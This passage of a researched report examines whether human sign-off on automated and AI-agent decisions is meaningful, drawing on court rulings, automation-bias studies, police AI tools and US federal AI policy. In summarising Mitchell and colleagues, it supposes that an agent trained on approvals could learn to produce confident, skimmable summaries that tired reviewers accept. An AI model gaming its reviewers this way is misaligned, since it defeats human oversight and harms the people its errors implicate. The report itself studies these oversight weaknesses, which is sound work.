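A Florida law from 2010 lets cities use cameras to catch drivers who run red lights. Only a traffic enforcement officer may issue the citation, but the law allows a city's agent to "review" the images first. Many cities hired the same company, American Traffic Solutions, which sorted the images and passed some of them to the police. An officer looked at these and clicked "accept" to approve a violation. The company's system then sent the notice and, if the owner did not respond, a citation with the officer's electronic signature.

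The courts dismissed a red-light camera citation that Eric Arem received in Hollywood, Florida. The city's contract had a private company make the "initial determination" that an image was good enough to prove a violation, and drop any image that was not. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (October 2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that the city had unlawfully handed its police power to the company. It reasoned that the company chose which cases the officer saw, and that the officer "merely acquiesces" in its decision. The same court had ruled the other way in April, according to CBS News' *Court Sides With Hollywood Motorist In Red-Light Camera Case*.

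Luis Torres Jimenez made a similar argument against the city of Aventura and lost. He did not dispute that he had turned right on red where a sign forbade it. Each month, the company sent about 5,000 of Aventura's images to the police and put about 3,000 in a queue that officers did not check for violations. It followed the city's written guidelines on matters such as which painted line marked the edge of an intersection. Workers sent doubtful images to the police under the motto "when in doubt, send it out".

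Officer Jeanette Castro, who had 13 years of experience, explained in court how she had decided Jimenez's case. She had watched the video and seen that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds, that the intersection did not allow turns on red, and that the car turned anyway.

The Florida Third District Court of Appeal upheld the program in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016). The court emphasized that the company had almost no discretion in sorting, that close calls went to the police, and that an identified officer gave each case "a full, professional review". The court did not object to software printing and mailing the citation, because it considered that clerical work.

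In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court affirmed on a narrower ground. Jimenez had dropped his argument about delegating police power, so the court mainly had to interpret the word "review" in the statute. It held that a company may examine the images for any purpose short of deciding whether there is probable cause. It also disapproved *Arem* to the extent that the two rulings conflicted. The three courts required different amounts of judgment from the officer:

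| Ruling | What the company could do | What the officer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Arem* (2014) | Review images, but not choose at its own discretion which ones the officer saw | More than accept the company's conclusion |
| *Jimenez*, appeals court (2016) | Sort images under strict rules and pass on every close call | Give each case a full professional review and take responsibility for it |
| *Jimenez*, Florida Supreme Court (2018) | Sort images under written guidelines | Decide whether there was probable cause |

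The Florida Supreme Court did not say how carefully an officer has to look. Its ruling interpreted Florida's traffic law and did not apply the Due Process Clause.

The two cities may have differed less than the results suggest. In *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* (2016), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal pointed out that the *Arem* court apparently had no testimony from the company about how the sorting worked. The *Arem* court may have inferred from the contract that Hollywood's officers were not deciding for themselves. Aventura's contract contained the same language until 2010. Aventura won partly because it could produce its guidelines, an officer who remembered her reasons, and a record of how often officers said no.

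That record showed that officers approved only 65 to 70% of the images they reviewed and rejected roughly 1,500 to 1,750 a month. This is good evidence that they were not approving everything. The record doesn't show how many of their approvals were wrong, and some rejections were inevitable because the company deliberately sent them doubtful images.

Reviewing a red-light violation is also much easier than reviewing an agent's investigation. Two photographs and a 12-second video contain nearly everything an officer needs. The images the company held back showed other incidents, so a sorting error usually meant that some other driver escaped a ticket. But if the burglary agent sets aside a gray sedan that was the burglar's car, the man it names suffers for the mistake.

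### Europe: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her only a general account of its method and said that lenders made the decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that the score was automated, and the difficult question was whether it was a decision.

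The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led to refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's concern that treating the score as mere preparation would create a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank that formally decided would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

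The test in the ruling is what usually happens after the machine produces its output. A police department could apply it by counting how often detectives depart from an agent's recommendation. If they almost never do, the agent is in practice making the decision, even if its recommendations are good. The ruling does not bind police investigating crimes, but its reasoning would be easy to apply to them.

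A case about air passengers went further and addressed what a human reviewer must do. Airlines send passenger records to national authorities in the EU, which use software to compare them with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive behind the system requires someone to review each match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

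In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review had found the software wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. The review therefore had to be a real check. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, describes two of the requirements. Countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for verifying a match, and the person affected must eventually learn enough to decide whether to go to court. The court also told authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion if it differs from the software's.

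The court also barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. It warned that nobody may be able to tell why an opaque system produced a match. An agent that makes up its search criteria as it goes would be hard to fit within this ruling, even if a person checked every name it returned.

### *Pintarich*: a letter that decided nothing

In Australia, a court found that a letter from the tax office contained no decision. Mr. Pintarich owed a large tax debt, part of it interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The office later demanded more interest. It explained that an officer had entered information into a template and a computer had generated a letter the officer did not intend.

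In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had concluded that Pintarich should be excused the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with technology, since machines now make some decisions without human thought, and that people should be able to rely on what the government tells them.

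The officer's actual intention was important in *Pintarich*, so the ruling may not apply where an agency deliberately lets software decide. Even so, the case shows a danger in defining a decision as a human mental process. The tax office was able to use the absence of human thought as an argument against Pintarich. If police could likewise say that an agent's choice to list someone was not a decision, that person might have nothing to challenge. The SCHUFA ruling avoids this problem by treating the machine's output as a decision because of its effects.

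### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the law professor Frank Pasquale argues that due process in all but trivial or routine cases should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human being, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He knew of no final court ruling on whether the decision-maker must be human. But the US due process cases all arose between people, and he thinks they implicitly require a human decision-maker.

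Part of his argument is that a company or agency could blame a machine for a bad decision, and nobody can punish a machine in a way it would feel. He also relies on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment. A judge who sends someone to jail could in principle go to jail too, which gives the judge a reason to take the decision seriously. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this has value even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

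Mercy and unusual facts are further reasons to have a human decide. An officer with probable cause may still choose not to arrest a man at night when he is alone with his children. An officer may also notice that the burglar on the video vaulted a fence and that the suspect uses a wheelchair, even if nobody told the software that this could matter. But a human may do neither. Walter Barry's caseworker, for example, followed procedure and closed his file a second time.

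In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concluded that none of the main justifications supports a general right to have a human decide. People's reasons can be as hard to inspect as a model's, and officials also judge individuals by generalizing from others. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", so courts would examine how well the government had designed and tested its system.

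Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, apply the *Mathews* test to automated systems. They argue that a system that makes fewer errors and costs less should pass easily, and that due process might one day require the government to use it. They note that human judgment is prone to fatigue, racial bias and a tendency to favor information that confirms existing beliefs. They cite one estimate that using an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. They also want agencies to test these systems thoroughly and let outsiders examine the main design choices.

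The two sides disagree first about what a hearing is for, and better test results for machines would not settle that. If a hearing's only purpose is to reach the right result, a machine that errs less often is better, and requiring a human to decide means accepting avoidable mistakes. Pasquale thinks a hearing also shows respect for the person it affects, and he complains that courts applying *Mathews* often leave this out.

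Coglianese and Lai compare machines with officials as they are, tired and inconsistent, while Pasquale describes what a responsible official owes people. Both approaches leave something out, because a right to a human decision is worth little if the human is rushed, and an algorithm may not perform as well in an agency that has stopped testing it as it did in a study.

A third disagreement is about whether anyone can measure the errors. A bail algorithm predicts common events, such as missed court dates, so researchers can check its predictions against many outcomes. Coglianese and Lai accept that automation needs this kind of data. Their example of a question without enough of it is whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a certain intersection on a certain day. The burglary agent faces almost the same question about a gray sedan. It may have plate reads, but nobody has a large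 set of similar burglaries with known answers to show how often it chooses the right car.

The case against having a human decide on arrests is still hypothetical, because it depends on test results that do not exist for police AI agents. Huq, Coglianese and Lai could turn out to be right about some narrow tasks, such as reading license plates. But a nominal sign-off is hard to defend on any theory, because it neither corrects the machine's errors nor gives the suspect the attention of a person who has considered his case.

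### Approving the arrest in the burglary case

Suppose the detective arrives in the morning, reads the agent's draft, and approves the arrest request without opening any of the evidence behind it. She has made a decision in the ordinary sense, since she could have refused. She also reached a conclusion and expressed it, which is all the *Pintarich* majority required. But she decided to trust the agent, without considering whether this sedan was at the house or whether this man was in the recording.

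The detective's approval would fall short of what the Florida appeals court described in 2016, where Officer Castro had watched the video herself. It would also fail the standard in *Ligue des droits humains*, because nobody checked the plate or face match. If detectives in her department nearly always approve such requests, the agent's recommendation would count as the decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

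A US court might still uphold the arrest, because it would ask whether the facts amounted to probable cause, not how long the detective spent on them. Her position would be weaker if the draft described work she had not done, such as "I compared the photographs," and she signed it unread. She would then have sworn to something false, perhaps recklessly enough to lose the protection of the warrant. She also could not say, as the officers in *Hensley* did, that she was relying on another officer's suspicion, because no officer had formed one.

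The judge's signature cannot fill the gap if the judge sees only the draft. To review the agent's five earlier choices, the detective would have to open the following:

| The agent's choice | What she would open | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The still and the partial plate | The original recording | Another frame shows the face or the plate more clearly |
| The sedan | Every plate read that fits | Another sedan passed closer to the time of the burglary |
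| The face | The full list of candidates, with scores | Several men scored almost the same |
| The address | The commercial records, with dates | The man's record is more than two years old |
| The draft | The draft next to the saved results | The draft leaves out the other sedans |

She can make a real decision the next morning, without having watched the agent work overnight, if the trace contains everything in the middle column and she has time to read it. She also needs the power to send the agent back to the plate reads, and a supervisor who does not demand reasons for her refusals alone.

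Even then, the trace will not include searches the agent never ran. If it never checked whether someone had stolen the sedan that week, she won't find out from the saved results. Before she signs, she has to consider what she would have looked for herself, and look for it.

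## What studies show about human sign-off

The burglary detective can test the agent's work if she has the trace, enough time and a reason to doubt it. Researchers have studied whether reviewers in similar positions test the work they are given, mostly in laboratories, courts and welfare offices rather than police stations. Some reviewers accept wrong output, which psychologists call automation bias, and others overrule correct output. How often each happens seems to depend on the task, the reviewer and how much effort checking takes.

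### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of these restricted decisions made "solely" by machine. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. The other seven required human input to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

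Green then compared these policies with experiments on how people use algorithms, and concluded that most of the evidence was against them. People were bad at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Explanations could make them trust a wrong answer more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Judges often overruled risk scores, but mostly to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

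Green also argued that oversight policies shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. The chief had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to give it to detectives, but the rule that a detective must check each match made the arrest look like the detective's failure alone.

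The review did not pool the studies statistically, so it gives no overall failure rate for oversight. It also predates today's agents, and many of the experiments used volunteers and simple risk scores. Green acknowledged an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of a scoring tool's errors. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Few agencies had done so.

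### Reviewers differ

A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with advice from an AI system. The analysis covered only easy trials in which the advice was wrong. The cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%), and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%).

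The result is encouraging about people who expect to make serious decisions, but the cadets still accepted about one wrong answer in twelve when the right one was easy to see. They also had no backlog of cases, and the experiment cannot show whether training, selection or motivation made them more careful.

Motivation could explain much of the disagreement between older studies about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays small sums per task and so rewards speed. The studies that did find bias found much less of it among experts doing familiar work. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies were few and differed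 in difficulty and subject. Detectives are experts with a stake in the outcome, but a detective with twenty overnight leads to clear also has a reason to hurry.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. In the burglary case, approving the draft takes one click, while rejecting it might mean checking every license plate record and explaining the delay to a supervisor. The size of the effect may not carry over to arrests, where the stakes are much higher than in data labeling.

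*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, reports that the advice has modest effects in laboratory studies and that judges in real courts often override recommendations. In one experiment, judges who saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time.

Overruling an algorithm helps only if the reviewer is right. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who used an algorithm in bail decisions, and found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. The better judges were less likely to release some defendants, including those accused of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample is small, but it suggests that a few reviewers notice useful facts the software lacks, while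 most add noise. To tell these groups apart, a police department would need to track how cases turned out as well as count overrides.

The best evidence in favor of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which experienced caseworkers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, some of them with an algorithm's help. Caseworkers who had the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income than those who did not. Their disparities were also smaller than those produced by following the algorithm alone, though the researchers had to simulate that rule because no agency was using it. Smaller disparities between groups do not show that each decision was correct.

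### Face matches

At step 3 of the burglary case, the agent picks a face and the detective judges whether it is the right one. She would make that judgment already knowing the agent's choice. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces, each labeled on the screen as the same person or two different people. Most labels were correct. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

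*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes a similar experiment by Howard and colleagues, which found that invented answers from another person could also bias people's decisions. Any earlier opinion may therefore bias a reviewer, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A second officer is a weaker check if they already know what the first one concluded.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, came closer to police work. They asked 149 adults to compare a surveillance image of a criminal with three faces that a program had supposedly found, none of which was the criminal's. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the top-scored face's similarity to the criminal at an average of 4.21 on a seven-point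 scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not change whom they accused. Among people who picked someone, about a third chose the face with each score.

In the other task, the researchers attached a random fact to each face. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% chose the man said to have been in prison at the time, and 23% chose the man said to have served in the Coast Guard.

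The two tasks used different faces, with white men in one and Black men in the other, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record is more misleading than a score. The participants were not trained examiners, and most did badly on an attention check. But the second result suggests a risk for agents, because they combine sources. The burglary agent takes its candidates from booking photographs, so the detective knows that each has been arrested before. Before she compares the faces, she may also have read that one candidate shares an address with the sedan's owner. The detective in the Lipps case similarly judged a resemblance after software had suggested it.

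When the software is very accurate, human review can make the results worse. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the real answers of a system that was right about every pair in the experiment. One pair in ten showed two different people. No participant matched the system's perfect score, so each would have done better by always agreeing with it. Compared with people who saw a similarity score, those who saw only a yes-or-no answer were biased toward answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The finding supports showing the score, but it doesn't justify trusting software on a blurred still, where the software makes mistakes.

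Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed London's Metropolitan Police trialling live face recognition on the street. They counted 42 alerts that officers had a chance to assess. The officers judged 26 credible, but only eight proved correct. Their review removed some errors by rejecting the other 16 alerts, but most of the people they stopped were not the people the software had named. The numbers are small, and the officers had to decide within seconds.

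An agency can also tell its officers not to check a system's result. ICE has done this if Representative Thompson is right that it treats a Mobile Fortify face match as definitive. He was relaying what officials had told him, which does not establish how officers behave. In January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon, both wrong. An officer under such a rule would have had to treat both names as definitive.

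### Three minutes for a warrant

After the detective signs, a judge has to approve the warrant. Utah's electronic system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to time the reviews. It covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually.

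| Outcome | Applications | Median review | Average review, without 17 extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 20 min 51 s |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 38 min 4 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 3 s |

About one review in ten took a minute or less. Judges did not spend noticeably more time on longer applications. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even without simple requests to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers, the median approval took 3 minutes 11 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved.

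Judges missed some errors. One spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone and issued a warrant that named no owner or place, only a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. Read literally, the warrant covered any phone matching that description. Another judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words for a no-knock night raid.

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that by its own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average is compatible with the study's main finding, because a few very long reviews can greatly raise an average but hardly affect the median. The study's own average was 9 minutes without the 17 longest cases and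 almost 23 minutes with them, but half of all reviews took about three minutes or less.

It is harder to say whether three minutes is too short. The median application had 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read, but roughly half of a typical application is standard text and the officer's qualifications. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which would take about two minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no standard for how long a review should take or how many applications deserved approval, and they could not read the rejected ones. Officers also have good reason to submit only strong applications. The judges had arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions to handle on the same shift, and the researchers warn against attributing their results to poor judging. Short reviews are also not new, since a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings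 found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

The Utah records end before police could have AI draft an application. Since review time barely rises with length, a judge could easily miss a sentence about the other gray sedans on page six of a fluent draft. Agents could also increase the number of applications. These rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, partly, the study suggests, because electronic filing made them less work. An agent that drafts an application overnight would reduce that work further.

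### *Velesaca v. Decker*

Reviewers can also be limited by what the software can recommend. Since about 2013, ICE has used a risk tool when deciding whether to detain people it has arrested while their immigration cases proceed. The tool could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention, or referral to a supervisor. According to plaintiffs in New York, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, which left detention as the only substantive recommendation. An officer then made the final decision.

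The federal judge's opinion in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives figures that the plaintiffs' expert took from ICE's records. Between 2013 and early June 2017, ICE's New York office released or set bond for 409 of the 874 people whom a risk assessment tool rated low in both danger and flight risk, or 47%. From then until September 2019, it did so for 12 of 322, or about 4%.

ICE denied having a policy against release. It said officers considered each person individually, that most people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people had been missing their hearings. None of this easily explains such a sharp change among people its own tool still rated low-risk. The judge found the plaintiffs clearly likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, and in March 2020 he granted an injunction against it. He relied on administrative law and the rule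 that agencies must follow their own regulations, not on a *Mathews* analysis.

The figures show that an officer's signature did little to protect low-risk people, but they are poor evidence of automation bias. The plaintiffs alleged that the office adopted its blanket policy at about the same time as ICE changed the tool, so the officers may have been following the policy, and ICE may have changed the tool to match it. The records also don't give a true override rate, because the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor. Staff in Michigan also worked within the system's rules, and the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings they helped make.

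People in custody could not have known that the tool could no longer recommend release. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm and publish how it worked, about eight years after ICE had started relying on it. In December 2020 the NYCLU (2020), which represented the plaintiffs, told the court that ICE was still using the altered tool and that the agency's witness could not identify any policy it had changed to comply. The two sides later settled, and everyone the office arrested gained a right to a fair assessment, as the Bronx Times reported in *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*. In 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking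 Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025).

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Many police officers already sign text that AI has written. In 2024, Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer fills in blanks, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate. Prosecutors and judges may then rely on the report as the officer's own account.

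The main selling point of AI report-writing software is speed. In a randomized trial with 85 officers and 755 reports in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI assistance had no significant effect on how long reports took (*No Man's Hand*, 2024). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also saw no significant time savings in a three-month trial. Officers may have spent the time they saved on careful corrections, or the drafts may never have saved them much. Neither trial measured how many of the software's errors the officers caught.

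Some errors are so obvious that no officer would sign the report. In Heber City, Utah, AI software that police were testing wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, were more worried about plausible mistakes, and told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

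Measuring how well officers review their drafts would require comparing what the software wrote with what the officer signed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft after an officer copied the edited text into the department's records and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The system did log that an officer had used it, but some departments could not produce a list of the reports it had helped write.

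Axon replied that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. But without the software's first draft, neither the company nor its critics can show how often officers find mistakes. A defense lawyer can still compare the report with the recording, but cannot tell whether a disputed sentence came from the officer's memory or from the software.

### Approving an agent's steps

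Programmers have more experience supervising agents than detectives do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The company cited the figure when it introduced a feature that lets software decide many of the requests instead.

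Most of these commands may well have been harmless, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. In other Anthropic data from the same year, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This can work well for code, which a programmer can test and usually restore, but police cannot undo an arrest in the same way.

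Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, queries and results faster than a person can read them.
2. The person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.
3. As the agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice at it and loses the skill needed to spot a mistake.
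4. The person is therefore least able to step in when the agent fails in an unusual way.

If a developer treats human approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. A police vendor could create the same problem by counting accepted leads as good leads.

The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it does not establish how quickly any of this happens. Some of its evidence is also thin, such as early results on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. One objection is that users will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan it is still carrying out. This reply is strongest for approvals given while the agent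 is running. It applies less to the burglary detective, who reads a finished trace in the morning and can review the steps one at a time if her caseload allows.

### What makes reviewers catch more errors

Researchers have tested several remedies, though mostly in other kinds of work. One is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this and similar designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Green considers the approach promising. It suits an overnight agent well, because the software can hold back its choice of sedan until the detective has looked at the plate reads and recorded her own.

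Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding confidence scores and criminal records from the person comparing the faces, showing the candidates in random order, and having a second person check the match without knowing the first person's answer. Their experiment did not test any of these measures, but an earlier study of fingerprint examiners supports random order. Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the lists that a fingerprint database had returned, and the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Shuffling would not stop examiners from favoring the top candidate, but that candidate would no longer always be the software's first choice. A second reviewer may also help less than a department expects. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* notes that when people matched faces in pairs, the better member's ability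 limited how well the pair did.

People also miss things they rarely see, a weakness that planted errors address. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People reviewing a very accurate agent would likewise see errors only rarely. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output, and Axon offers departments a setting that puts obvious mistakes into Draft One's drafts. A fair test of a detective would need plausible mistakes, such as an address record two years out of date, and someone would have to remove each one before police acted on it.

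The evidence for lower volume is weaker. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that the likelihood of accepting a computer reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit. They observed existing practice and did not assign workloads at random, so busier visits may have differed in other ways. The clinicians also tended to dismiss reminders, whereas an overloaded detective would probably tend to approve requests.

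Accountability has been better tested. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues put students in a flight simulator with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not help in the same way. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval only when staff overrule the software, much as CSG proposed for Michigan. Green lists this among the practices researchers still need to evaluate.

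Departments could also track how long each review takes and how often reviewers disagree. Mitchell and colleagues propose this but warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adjust their behavior to whatever their managers measure. A detective expected to reject one lead in ten could meet the target by rejecting unimportant leads, and she could lengthen her recorded review times by leaving files open without reading them. Tests with planted errors are harder to pass this way, because the department already knows which leads she should reject.

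## Laws that already require notice, appeal or human review

Laws already in force require safeguards such as a human decision-maker, an explanation or an appeal. Each law applies only when an agency makes a certain kind of decision, uses a certain kind of tool or writes a certain kind of document, so an AI agent may trigger a rule at one step and none at the next. A Utah bill proposed a less familiar requirement, that police departments disclose whether they plant obvious errors in AI-drafted documents to test their officers. The state Senate voted 28–0 for it in February 2026, but it never passed the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

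### M-25-21, the US budget office's memo

OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, to replace a Biden administration memo. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

M-25-21 binds federal agencies such as the FBI and ICE, but not state or local police. It does not cover national security systems, and its safeguards do not apply to the intelligence community, which includes parts of the FBI. It is an instruction to agencies, so a suspect probably could not sue to enforce it. The memo appears to still be in force in December 2026, since Homeland Security revised its own AI directive in line with it that September and there is no sign that it has been replaced.

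The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. According to AGORA's copy of *Memo 25-21* (2025), the police uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact include identifying criminal suspects, matching faces, tracking private vehicles over time in public places, and digital forensics. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

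For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system for harm, with periodic human review where feasible;
- train operators to interpret the output;
- provide suitable human oversight and accountability;
- give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

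Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any system that does not.

The earlier memo generally told agencies to inform people when AI contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 leaves this out, which weakens the appeal process. An agency can also rely on an existing appeal process. After an arrest, for example, the FBI could point to the criminal courts.

Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must generally publish a summary.

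The most important limit for AI agents is in a footnote, under which AI can be part of a decision "pipeline" in a presumed category without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Suppose an FBI investigator had used the burglary agent. If the Bureau treated the whole overnight run as one use, the output would be a recommendation to arrest a man, and the safeguards would almost certainly apply. But if it listed the plate search, face search and address lookup as separate uses, it could describe each as a lead for someone else to weigh. M-25-21 applies to AI functions rather than whole information systems, and it has no rule for deciding where one use ends and the next begins.

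### What Justice and Homeland Security have reported

The classification also affects what agencies disclose in the AI inventories they publish each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let them report some ordinary commercial software in bulk but required a separate entry for every high-impact use.

FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* counts 315 AI uses in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, 114 of them high-impact. The department labeled four as agentic, up from none the year before. The label is a poor guide to what an investigative agent does, because one of the four is PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. In its entry for Clearview AI, the department wrote that a face match is only a lead, "never grounds for law enforcement actions", and that investigators must corroborate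 it. This is a good rule, but the same wording would also help an agency argue that a face search is not a principal basis for any action.

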